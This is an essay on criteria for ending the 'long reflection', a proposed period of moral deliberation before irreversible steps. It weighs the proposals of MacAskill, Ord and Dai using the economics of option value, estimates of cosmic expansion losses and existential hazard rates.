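# When to Stop Reflecting: Criteria for Ending a Long Deliberation About Values

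## What the long reflection is and why its ending is a question

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking major irreversible steps. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who proposed it, imagined it lasting centuries or longer. They would delay steps as large as settling other galaxies, remaking the human body and mind, or building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work). Most of the discussion since has been among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future.

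MacAskill bases the proposal on past moral errors. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, introduce his view with Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of democracy and international cooperation who also thought that women had no place in civil society. In the interview, MacAskill's own example was Aristotle, who was able and morally serious but accepted slavery because he thought that some people could not live well without it. If such people could be so wrong, MacAskill argued, people today have probably made equally serious mistakes without noticing, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take its mistakes with it. He concluded that humanity should do much more moral inquiry and keep its options open in the meantime, and the long reflection applies this advice to a whole civilisation.

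In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, Ord made the long reflection the second stage of a three-stage plan for humanity. Existential risks are those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Humanity first reaches existential security, where these risks are low and stay low. It then holds the long reflection, and afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential, guided by what it has learned. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compared the sequence to looking after a house, in which you first put out the fires, then fit alarms and sprinklers, then work out how best to use what you have, and only then use it. He defended the order by pointing out that only people alive now can get humanity through the present dangers, while later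 generations can consider what an ideal world would be.

Security has to come early because a long reflection would probably not survive the current level of risk. Ord puts the existential risk of this century at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, a thousand-year reflection would have roughly a 16 percent chance of reaching its end. Even at a steady 1 percent per century, which Ord calls an excellent start, humanity would last only about a hundred more centuries on average, and a 10,000-year reflection would have about a 37 percent chance of reaching its end. Ord therefore wants the risk to keep falling. If it began at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance that no existential catastrophe ever happened would be slightly above 90 percent.

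The stages are harder to separate than the plan suggests. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry kept by the effective altruism community, records an objection that it credits to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. Nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform. Ord anticipates part of this in *The Precipice*. He grants that protecting humanity's future means locking in a commitment to avoid catastrophe, and he suggests making the commitment very hard to overturn but not absolute, as constitutions do. He also allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to wait for security. His answer works fairly well for a promise to be careful, but less well for a world government strong enough to enforce the promise,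 which might be impossible to dismantle afterwards. Still, the objection leaves plenty for the second stage to decide, since a secure humanity could remain on Earth for a long while before deciding what to do with the galaxies.

### The proposed lengths

Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to about a million years. MichaelA (2020) collected the early estimates in *Quotes about the long reflection*. In the January 2018 interview, MacAskill spoke of tens of thousands of years, and imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. That September, on the AI Alignment Podcast, he suggested "a period of a million years or something". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Ord guesses in *The Precipice* that it would be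 worth reflecting for centuries or more, and longer still about a project such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years anyway. MichaelA suspected that the reflection should last, or at least would last, under 10,000 years.

These figures are guesses and are presented as such. They are judgments about how much time would be worth spending, more than forecasts of how long moral philosophy will take. MacAskill argues for 10,000 years on grounds of proportion. Humanity or its successors may be around for billions of years, so 10,000 is next to nothing, much as a person ought to spend at least a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. The comparison holds up numerically. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion, and the same fraction of the hours worked in a forty-year career is a little under an hour.

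But an argument of this form shows only that humanity could spare the time. It works for 10,000 years and almost as well for a million, which is perhaps why MacAskill could move from one to the other within a year without visibly changing his view. Because the argument from proportion doesn't depend on what the people reflecting have found out, it would give them no reason to stop if they had settled every question that mattered by year 300, or to continue if they were still hopelessly confused in year 10,000.

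Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that the reflection could last as long as it needs to, and MacAskill spoke of taking as long as the question requires. This is a more sensible aim than a number of years, but it leaves open how anybody would recognise that the reflection had lasted long enough. These descriptions lack a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding whether to go on or to act, given what people have learned so far.

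A civilisation that stops reflecting too early may make its errors permanent, a condition usually called lock-in, but one that never stops will not reach the third stage of Ord's plan, however wise it becomes. Some people might not mind never stopping. One reader of MacAskill's Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggested in reply that society should perhaps never give a final answer to how it ought to live, even aeons from now. Anyone who holds this view still has to say which irreversible acts, if any, a civilisation may perform while its answer remains provisional.

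### What would go on and what would wait

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection. He offers the Renaissance as a model, with intellectual projects running for centuries across many fields. This is milder than the version critics have sometimes attacked, in which a whole planet does nothing but philosophy. When Andy Fitch interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord added that many people would have other things to do. Anyone could join the public conversation, whose subjects would include how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common, and whether separate civilisations would need a constitution to prevent war between them.

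MacAskill's 10 billion debaters sound like a far larger commitment. MichaelA doubted that MacAskill meant the number literally and suggested that most of those people might contribute indirectly, for instance by keeping the economy running.

The restraint, the ban or delay on irreversible acts during reflection, would cover much less than all new technology. In a 2026 comment on Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that he and MacAskill had proposed holding back radical technologies and choices, and gave superintelligence and humanity's spread through the galaxy as examples. He complained that Hanson and others argue against a straw man in which nothing new is allowed until the whole reflection is over. On his account, people would delay a dangerous technology until they were sure its risk was low, had found a low-risk version, or had established that the risk could not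 be avoided. They could then adopt whatever they judged worth adopting. This fits the standard in *The Precipice*, which applies to one bold act at a time and does not require a completed theory of value.

Neither philosopher has said much about how to organise the inquiry. In 2018 MacAskill wanted to leave as much open as possible, including the method of moral reasoning, and named only improvements that he thought good on nearly any view: more intelligence, better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more time. Ord is wary of any formal structure. He observed in his 2026 comment that philosophy had advanced for three thousand years without one, and that trying to formalise the process could leave humanity stuck in a trap. Like the Renaissance, an inquiry without formal structure may have nobody who can declare it finished, as the chair of a constitutional convention can by calling the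 final vote.

### Before or after superintelligence

For years it was unclear whether the reflection was meant to come before or after humanity built a superintelligence. When Dai asked Ord, he replied that he had imagined it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. Ord argued that humanity doesn't need to risk building such a system to think well. In a well-managed world, he said, it could develop many narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica.

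Ord's memory of MacAskill's position is hard to reconcile with the 2018 interviews. In January MacAskill described a civilisation with far greater technological power and "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". In September his host, Lucas Perry, described a timeline in which people solve the problem of controlling AI on the way to superintelligence and reflect afterwards, and MacAskill agreed that the million years of philosophy came next. But he said it would be reckless to tell an AI that runs the economy to work out what is right and then do it, even for someone sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths to find. He preferred AI systems that would supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people kept making the moral judgements, or handed that role over only gradually.

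MacAskill's recent work is about the period after the transition to advanced AI. His *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies this transition, uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not yet reached a near-best future but is on course to, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be like. He treats the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. Other possible features he lists are material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and deliberation arranged so that better arguments win out over time.

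The footnoted version of the essay defines viatopia more strictly. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing would qualify. People could use this definition to judge whether they have reached a good waystation, but it doesn't specify when they should leave.

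In another footnote, MacAskill writes that superintelligence could supply so much thinking so quickly that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, and he considers it unwise to build a long duration into the concept. Ord, by contrast, put the ideal at thousands of years in a 2026 comment. They may not differ much about how much thinking is needed, but they are picturing different thinkers working at different speeds, so a number of years is a poor stopping rule even as an approximation. A criterion that could serve both versions would have to refer to the state of the inquiry, or to what further inquiry is likely to yield.

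### The Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026), a computer engineer who has written for many years about AI and philosophy, objects that the phrase "long reflection" misleadingly implies that humans have mainly lacked time to think. He thinks humans are flawed in ways that more thinking by the same humans may not repair, and he lists eight flaws. People have no workable moral framework. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and poor judges of how bad they are. Much of everyday morality is a status game that discourages careful thought, and the desire for power and rank drives people far more than they admit when they discuss the future. They are easy to manipulate with flattery or a plausible argument. They do not understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it, and they underestimate these problems as a whole, so they reach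 for partial solutions. Dai would have humanity hold off from superintelligence and other extremely powerful technologies while it works on these flaws, and he acknowledges that the work may fail.

Ord replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He thought Dai's list described abilities that people would have to improve during a long reflection, and admitted that he had not explicitly considered many of them when he wrote his book. He was not wholly persuaded, and said he was unsure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. They also disagree about the order of events. Dai believes existential security can come only once the correction is largely finished, because an uncorrected humanity might go wrong at any point or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the urgent dangers first, and he expects the later traps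 to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Even so, Dai and Ord both base their hope on the moral progress humans have made over thousands of years through a messy process that nobody designed. Dai calls this progress mysterious. Another commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that machines made slavery less useful and cameras made it more rewarding to be seen behaving well. If such changes explain most of the progress, the past record is weaker evidence that argument will produce the rest. Argument may still have contributed, but neither Dai nor Ord has shown how much of the progress came from reflection, and a large part of their case is extrapolation from that progress.

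Dai's view also adds a condition for ending the reflection. MacAskill originally described it as done when people know what is valuable, but on Dai's view they must also have become people whose claim to know this deserves trust. The only people available to judge that are the ones whose judgement is in doubt. Dai would continue until humanity can "rightly justify" reshaping the universe as it wishes, but he offers no test for that.

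The writings on the long reflection hint at four kinds of criterion for ending it. The first weighs gain against cost, so that reflection continues for as long as it is expected to improve the eventual choice by more than the delay loses. MacAskill's remark that 10,000 years is a small loss fits this criterion. The second is agreement. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wanted a consensus that people in a thousand years could be expected to share, or the best available compromise if the disagreement proved intractable. The third is confidence. *The Precipice* would let humanity act once it is sure enough of the broad shape of its goal. The fourth is a procedure fixed in advance, such as a deadline or a required majority. Ord suggests in an endnote that choices that would close off many others might need a large supermajority.

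## What exactly would end: irreversible acts and the value of waiting

Ending the long reflection could mean that people stop inquiring into what is valuable, lift the restraint on irreversible acts, or commit to one vision of the future. A civilisation could do these things separately, whereas a committee usually does them all together when it finishes talking, votes and starts work. A good rule for doing one of them could be a bad rule for doing another.

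People could stop inquiring but keep the restraint. They might lose interest in moral philosophy, or decide they had nothing more to learn from it, and keep banning starships out of habit. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, feared that people would get so used to a static world that they would never leave it.

The restraint could also end without humanity ever deciding to end it, even while inquiry continued. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that a group might break away early if it thought reaching the galaxy first was worth more than waiting. If everyone expected somebody to do this, waiting would look pointless and more groups would be tempted to leave. Philosophers might still find the right answer after the ships had left, but too late for some of the most important decisions.

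People could agree on a vision and still keep the restraint, because they might not know how to achieve it safely. Suppose everyone agreed that the galaxy should be full of happy beings, and that digital minds would be the way to fill it using the fewest resources. They would still have to find out whether such minds feel anything. In his 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord counts scientific work as part of the reflection, including work on the limits of what humanity can achieve and on what it would give up by taking a particular route.

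Humanity could also lift the restraint without agreeing on a vision. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagined dividing the universe among 10 billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good but perhaps not the best, since many people might miss the correct moral view if there is one. Humanity would not have chosen a single future, but the division might be as hard to undo as any single plan.

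### Ord's act-by-act standard

In *The Precipice*, Ord says the reflection's distant aim is a final answer to which future would be best for humanity, but that people may act much earlier. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes his explanation of what he would accept as an answer. It could be the true one, if moral questions have true answers, or else the one people would converge on under ideal reflection, with a compromise as the last resort. The blogger worried that people would need to settle on such an answer once and for all before they could act on it, which would be dangerous if everyone had made the same mistake.

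Ord writes that humanity need not finish deliberating about its values before moving forward. It does need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold and potentially irreversible action, meaning one that could plausibly lock in substantial parts of humanity's future. He does not quantify "sufficiently".

Under this approach, reflection would end at different times for different acts. People might approve a change to the human lifespan in year 200 and leave other galaxies alone until year 5,000. They would never have to wait before doing things that they could easily undo or were already confident about. The restraint would shrink with each act they approved, and might have no definite end date. A civilisation could even do most of what it wanted without ever reaching a final answer about its values.

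However, the approvals would affect one another. If people first approved large changes to the human mind, the changed people would then decide about the galaxies. An act that looks modest by itself may therefore deserve a stricter test because it could affect later decisions. Ord comes close to this point in an endnote about minimising lock-in, where he observes that anyone who wants to keep options open has a reason to close off an option that would close off many others.

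### What waiting is worth

To apply Ord's standard to a particular act, people need to know what they would gain by postponing it. Economists worked out the basic answer in the 1970s while studying decisions about land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about projects with uncertain environmental costs. Such planners overlook option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

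The reasoning is clearest in a two-period version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out later. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again in the next period, by which time the benefits of each use will be known. Developed land stays developed. A conventional analyst works out the average benefit of each use and picks the larger. A planner who waits can find out which use is better and then pick that one. If X is the uncertain benefit of acting compared with not acting, the comparison is

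E[max(X, 0)] ≥ max(E[X], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is what a planner expects from learning X and then choosing, and the right side is what a planner expects from choosing on the average alone. The left side is never smaller, and the gap between them is the option value, before subtracting any cost of delay.

Suppose that an irreversible act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. Since this is better than nothing, a conventional analyst would go ahead. But suppose that people could wait, learn which outcome they would get, and act only if it was the good one, losing 5 percent of the gain to the delay. Waiting would then be worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75 on average. Acting at once would be better only if the delay destroyed more than 80 percent of the gain. The calculation uses only averages, so this result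 doesn't depend on a special dislike of risk.

Now suppose people can undo the act if it goes wrong, so a mistake loses them 0.2 in total instead of 8. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.9, which is more than the 4.75 from waiting. People are just as uncertain as before and would learn just as much by waiting, but they now lose more by delaying than by risking a mistake. A restraint that also covered this act would make them worse off.

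MacAskill advised in 2018 that people value both moral options and moral information, and Fisher explains why each depends on the other. The option to postpone a decision has value only if people learn something while they wait, and what they learn has value only if they can still act on it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance.

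The value of waiting falls quickly when reflection is less reliable. If reflection gave the right verdict 60 percent of the time, people who followed it in the first version of the example could expect about 1.33, only a little more than the 1 from acting at once. At 56 percent, they would do slightly worse than by acting at once. Stocker doubts that there is a single best way of organising society. If he is right, a long delay might still help people find terms they could live with, but they would not learn which of their rival ideals was correct.

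Economists' estimates of option value in real cases vary a good deal. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified keeping more of them. But the effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated that people valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement, although the sample was only 158 people. There is no comparable estimate for a choice about the far future, and one would be harder to make because people are also uncertain about the values they would use to measure the result.

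Economists have also disagreed about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices, which matters here because settlement could proceed by degrees. Some found that with continuous choices and more complicated benefits, the prospect of learning need not lead people to hold back. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the general result holds widely and that the real exceptions are somewhat special. In their version, people who expect to learn more should choose something at least as close to the most flexible option as people who expect to learn less. The most flexible option is not always to do nothing. Humanity might have more choices open to it in a thousand years if it had a few self-sufficient settlements in the solar system than if it stayed on a single planet.

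### Four hard cases

Self-replicating probes are machines that travel to another star or galaxy, build copies of themselves from the material there and send the copies onwards. Launching them is about as close as people could come to the −8 version of the example. Nothing travels faster than light, so a probe launched at nearly that speed would keep most of its lead over anything sent after it. A radio signal could overtake it, so the builders could design it to obey a recall order. But the expansion of space would eventually carry the most distant probes beyond the reach of any signal, and by then they might have copied themselves many times and fortified whatever they held. The case for waiting is strong, because people could first learn a good deal about what is worth building out there and how to keep the settlers from fighting one another.

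Nobody can recall a radio message to extraterrestrials either, but it is less clear what people would learn by waiting to send one. They don't know whether anyone is listening or how the listeners would respond, and they might find out through centuries of astronomy but not through moral philosophy. If the astronomers found nothing, humanity would be hardly better placed to decide than it is today. Most such messages would probably reach nobody and change nothing, so an act can be irreversible without being important. But a message that did reach somebody could give away information that humanity later wished it had kept, and people would have to judge whether that chance was large enough for Ord's standard to apply.

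Whether people can correct an AI depends partly on how they design it. An AI that they can switch off and retrain is closer to the version of the example in which the loss from a mistake is 0.2, and they might do well to try it early and learn from using it. But they could be wrong about which kind they had built. If the loss from a mistake is 0.2 when they can undo it and 8 when they cannot, acting at once beats waiting only if they are more than about 96 percent sure that they can undo it. Some people might also want an AI that nobody can correct, for instance to stop distant settlements from going to war. Such an enforcer would be useful only as long as nobody could reverse the decision to build it, so people would have good reason to leave that decision until late.

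Changes to human minds can be irreversible in practice without being physically permanent. A drug that removed all sadness might wear off within a day, but perhaps nobody who took it would ever want to stop. The planner in Fisher's example wants the same things before and after learning what the land is worth, whereas taking the drug alters the person who would judge whether it was a mistake. If that person reports being content, the contentment may be one of the drug's effects. Waiting to reflect further raises a related difficulty, because MacAskill hoped that intellectually augmented people might do some of the reflecting, and Stocker objects that augmentation is one of the main things the reflection is supposed to examine. Testing temporary changes in a few volunteers, with unchanged people helping to judge the results, would avoid part of the problem.

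People may be able to learn some things only by acting. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people have moral evidence only about situations they have experienced, and compares humanity to a teenager who decides to become a doctor because it would make her parents proud. She trains for more than ten years and finds within a month that she hates the work. The commenter would have society take a small step, see what happens and deliberate again before the next one. A few weeks in a hospital could have helped the teenager more than extra years of thinking. This is a reason to keep the restraint narrow enough to allow small trials, provided that people can undo them.

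### Slow change

Option value is easiest to apply to a single act on a known date, but Hanson thinks that much irreversible change comes from many small, local choices that are correlated with other people's choices and with later ones. Within a few decades, these choices often add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort, even where reversal is possible in principle. The spread of cars is a familiar example. No single family's purchase committed a country to cars, but after fifty years many of the houses, shops and jobs were in places that only drivers could easily reach. Hanson argues that preventing all such change for centuries would take coordination that amounted to a world government, far stronger and more intrusive than what is needed to prevent nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics.

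A useful definition of an irreversible act includes one that people could undo only by making sacrifices nobody would accept. Hanson's slow changes are irreversible in this sense. Limiting the restraint to changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle would not help much, because hardly anything except extinction would qualify.

Ord replied in 2026 that he and MacAskill had only ever meant to hold back radical technologies and choices. This is a good answer to the charge that a long reflection would have to freeze society. Controlling a few technologies for centuries would still require enforcement everywhere, which may be more than any government can manage, but it would be closer to arms control than to supervising everyone's ordinary decisions.

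The reply is weaker where a series of small steps leads to one of the radical things that Ord wants to delay. Better treatments for Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses of old age could gradually produce people who hardly age, and no single treatment would stand out as the one to forbid. A long run of improvements might also bring the narrow AI tools that Ord would allow close to superintelligence without anyone deciding to build one. Judging acts one at a time misses this kind of change, so people would also have to review the accumulated change at intervals, or limit the total in advance, as safety rules do for workers exposed to radiation. Ord's reply includes neither safeguard, though he could add one without giving up his standard.

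Values may drift even without new technology. People in year 1,000 might hold values that nobody in year 1 had argued for or would have accepted, and they might feel no loss. A restraint strong enough to stop this drift would probably also stop the messy moral progress that Ord is counting on, so he is right not to extend the restraint to drift.

But the restraint then protects people's power to choose among futures, not the values they will use to choose. Ord expects traps to develop slowly, but that is not enough of a safeguard, since people in cities built around cars noticed the drawbacks long before they could do much about them.

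### Option value for those who fear bad futures

Lukas Gloor argues that the usual case for keeping options open has less force for people with "downside-focused" views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. His article, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, is quoted at length by MichaelA. People with these views are often told that they should still prioritize preventing extinction, because later generations will be better placed to decide what matters and, if they conclude that avoiding suffering matters most, can decline to settle space or do it with great care.

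Gloor replies that this protects the downside-focused view when it least needs protection. If careful and compassionate thinkers control the future and are willing to change course, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events accidentally pass a point of no return and such people never get to choose.

Suppose, for illustration, that if humanity survives, there is a 90 percent chance of a careful reflection, worth the 4.75 of the earlier example, and a 10 percent chance of a future that nobody controls. Someone who values the uncontrolled future at −5 will value survival at about 3.8 overall. Someone who values that future at −100, because of the suffering it might contain, will value survival at about −5.7. Both place the same value on the reflection, but for the second person it doesn't make up for the risk.

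Gloor grants that later generations will know more, may discover considerations that change how people should think about bad futures, and will still have some risk to reduce after a long reflection. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

He argues against giving priority to preventing extinction, and his argument does not count in the same way against the restraint. People who fear bad futures have a strong reason to want to delay settling the galaxy, since settlement could multiply whatever had gone wrong on Earth, but they have less reason to trust that the delay will hold. They might accept a shorter reflection in exchange for better protection against the worst accidents, or want humanity to prohibit some kinds of cruelty permanently before the reflection is over, even if that means a little lock-in.

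## What waiting costs

In the earlier example of an act worth +10 or −8, waiting lost 5 percent of the gain, but that figure was only illustrative. For settling other galaxies, we can use physics to estimate the loss from waiting 10,000 years, which is about 0.0002 percent, or 25,000 times smaller. Other losses are harder to measure, and some could be far larger, especially from the risk that a catastrophe destroys humanity while it is still deliberating. Moral views also differ on which losses count, so two groups could accept the same figures and still want to stop deliberating at different times.

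### Lost stars and galaxies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt to count what delay loses. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars that shine on empty space and use up energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support

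10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

human lives at a time. A century's delay therefore forgoes about 10^38 lives, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also gives an estimate based on 10 billion biological humans around each star. That still comes to more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay uses up only a small part of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that for someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

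Later writers have often used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if humanity never expands. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* collects several examples and recommends keeping the phrase for the loss from delay. The distinction matters because the loss from delay is far smaller. In an edit to the entry, Pablo (2023) put it at perhaps a billionth of all attainable value per decade.

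Bostrom's count treats starlight as the fuel, so every year of unused starlight is a loss. But Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. A civilisation that could use black holes this way would still have nearly all of its fuel after a long wait. It might even choose to wait longer, because the universe is cooling and erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings. Other researchers have questioned how useful this would be.

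Galaxies that move out of reach are a more definite loss. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent from Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion.

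Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, the same figure he gave in *The Precipice*. About 20 billion galaxies are within the limit, and roughly three pass out of reach every year.

A 10,000-year reflection would therefore lose about 0.0002 percent of the reachable galaxies. A million years would lose 0.02 percent, and about 50 million years would lose 1 percent. The loss becomes serious with longer delays, reaching about 20 percent after a billion years. After roughly 150 billion years, humanity could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. The percentages are much the same for ships travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster, though slower ships would reach far fewer galaxies to begin with. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating.

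In his 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord described millions of years as an upper bound on how long humanity can wait before it starts losing appreciable fractions of its future. If cosmic expansion were the only source of loss, waiting even the million years that MacAskill once suggested would lose little of that future.

In absolute terms, the same loss is enormous. Ten thousand years of delay would put some 30,000 galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord argues that the fraction lost is usually what matters, because anything that improves the whole future improves it in all the galaxies that remain. A year of waiting would be worthwhile if it made what humanity did in each galaxy better by one part in 5 billion. But the benefit has to reach all those galaxies. If one generation put off settlement for a year only to save itself the expense, it would be trading three galaxies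 for a small gain on one planet, and anyone who adds up welfare across all possible people should think that a terrible trade.

Bostrom notes that the loss matters to utilitarians and also on views that value friendship, character or beauty, provided that these goods add up across people and count equally whenever they occur. It matters less to people who mainly value diversity, since 20 billion galaxies would probably contain almost all the variety that another 30,000 could add. People with the downside-focused views that Gloor describes might be glad if some of the galaxies stayed empty. On a person-affecting view, which is concerned with people who exist or will exist, the missing lives are not a loss, because nobody is worse off for never having been born.

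The loss is a tiny fraction only if a happy life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it. If people valued the future 0.1 percent less for each year they had to wait, a 10,000-year delay would leave it with about 1/22,000 of its value. Bostrom says his argument still holds with some discounting of this kind, but the case for a reflection lasting thousands of years would hold only if the discount rate were very low.

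### The risk of catastrophe during the wait

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe or a breakdown ends the reflection. If it stays at h, the chance that this happens within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Small annual risks add up over the periods that MacAskill and Ord have in mind:

| Hazard rate | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 63% | over 99.9% |
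| 1 in 10,000 a year | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 0.1% | 1% |

Even the risk in the last row far outweighs the loss of galaxies. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 1 percent risk means losing 1 percent of the future on average, which is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same 10,000 years. The two losses would be equal only if the annual risk fell to one in 5 billion. Bostrom's argument for patience assumes that delay makes humanity safer. If humanity is in more danger while it waits than it would be after acting, the same argument favors haste.

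Only the extra risk counts against waiting, though, because some risk would remain after the restraint ended. Ord expects a civilisation with independent settlements on many planets and around many stars to withstand disasters better than one confined to a single place, but he also thinks war or a harmful ideology could spread between settlements. If settling space eliminated a one-in-a-million annual risk, the extra risk from waiting 10,000 years would be the full 1 percent. If it removed only a tenth of the annual risk, the extra risk would be about 0.1 percent. For an act that would raise the risk, such as building a superintelligence that people did not know how to control, this part of the calculation favours waiting.

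A breakdown of the reflection might do much less damage than a catastrophe. If an impatient group launched its ships early, humanity would still have a future and would lose mainly what further reflection could have added to it. The loss would be greater if the launch started a war or gave somebody cruel control of the galaxies. A single hazard rate that combines every way the reflection might end is useful for estimating how long it is likely to last, but not how much would be lost if it ended.

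Existential security has to last much longer than the reflection. If humanity wanted to survive until the last stars burned out, about 10^14 years from now, with a total risk of only 0.1 percent, it could afford an average annual risk of

0.001 ÷ 10^14 = 10^−17.

To survive a 10,000-year reflection with the same total risk, about 0.1%, humanity would have to keep its annual risk to 10^−7, or one in 10 million. That is still very demanding, but the limit is ten billion times higher than the one for lasting until the stars go out. Humanity could therefore be safe enough to reflect well before it was safe enough to last that long.

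It would be hard to know that either standard had been met. Ten thousand years without a catastrophe would be good evidence only that the annual risk had been below about 3 in 10,000, and only survivors could look at the record. People would have to rely on their understanding of particular dangers, and there will be some that nobody has thought of. Someone in 1500, for example, could not have worried about a solar storm cutting off the power.

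Waiting is less dangerous if the risk falls over time. In Ord's example of a 1 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each century, about half of the total risk comes in the first seven centuries. After 5,000 years, the risk for the next century would be only about 0.005 percent. Each further century of reflection would add less risk than the one before, so people who had already waited a long time would have less reason to stop because of the danger than people who had just begun. If the risk were constant, surviving a long wait wouldn't make the next century any safer.

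Almost everyone would count extinction as a loss, but people would weigh it differently. It outweighs nearly everything else for someone who values all possible future lives equally. Others might care only about people already alive. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion people. He put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction was very important but not overriding.

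### The people who live through it

A reflection could be excellent for humanity as a whole and still be bad for the people who have to live through it. Stocker makes this complaint by citing Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote about the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen asked whether people now alive should be condemned to be caryatids, the carved figures that support buildings, holding up a floor for others to dance on one day. "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal," he wrote, and he wanted workers to have at least their wages, or some pleasure in the work. Stocker asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to give up their own interests for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are.

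How much people would give up during the reflection depends on what it rules out. A ban on leaving the galaxy would take almost nothing from them, because they would have died long before reaching another one. Ord's version of the reflection lets ordinary life and most progress continue, so it comes close to meeting Herzen's demand that each generation be rewarded for its work. A ban on superintelligence might deprive people of much more, if such a system could have cured their diseases or stopped their ageing.

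Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to measure that larger loss for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, life expectancy would rise to around 1,400 years. A launch that had a probability x of killing everyone would still lengthen the average life if

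(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the promised medicine. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, it would drop to about 33 percent.

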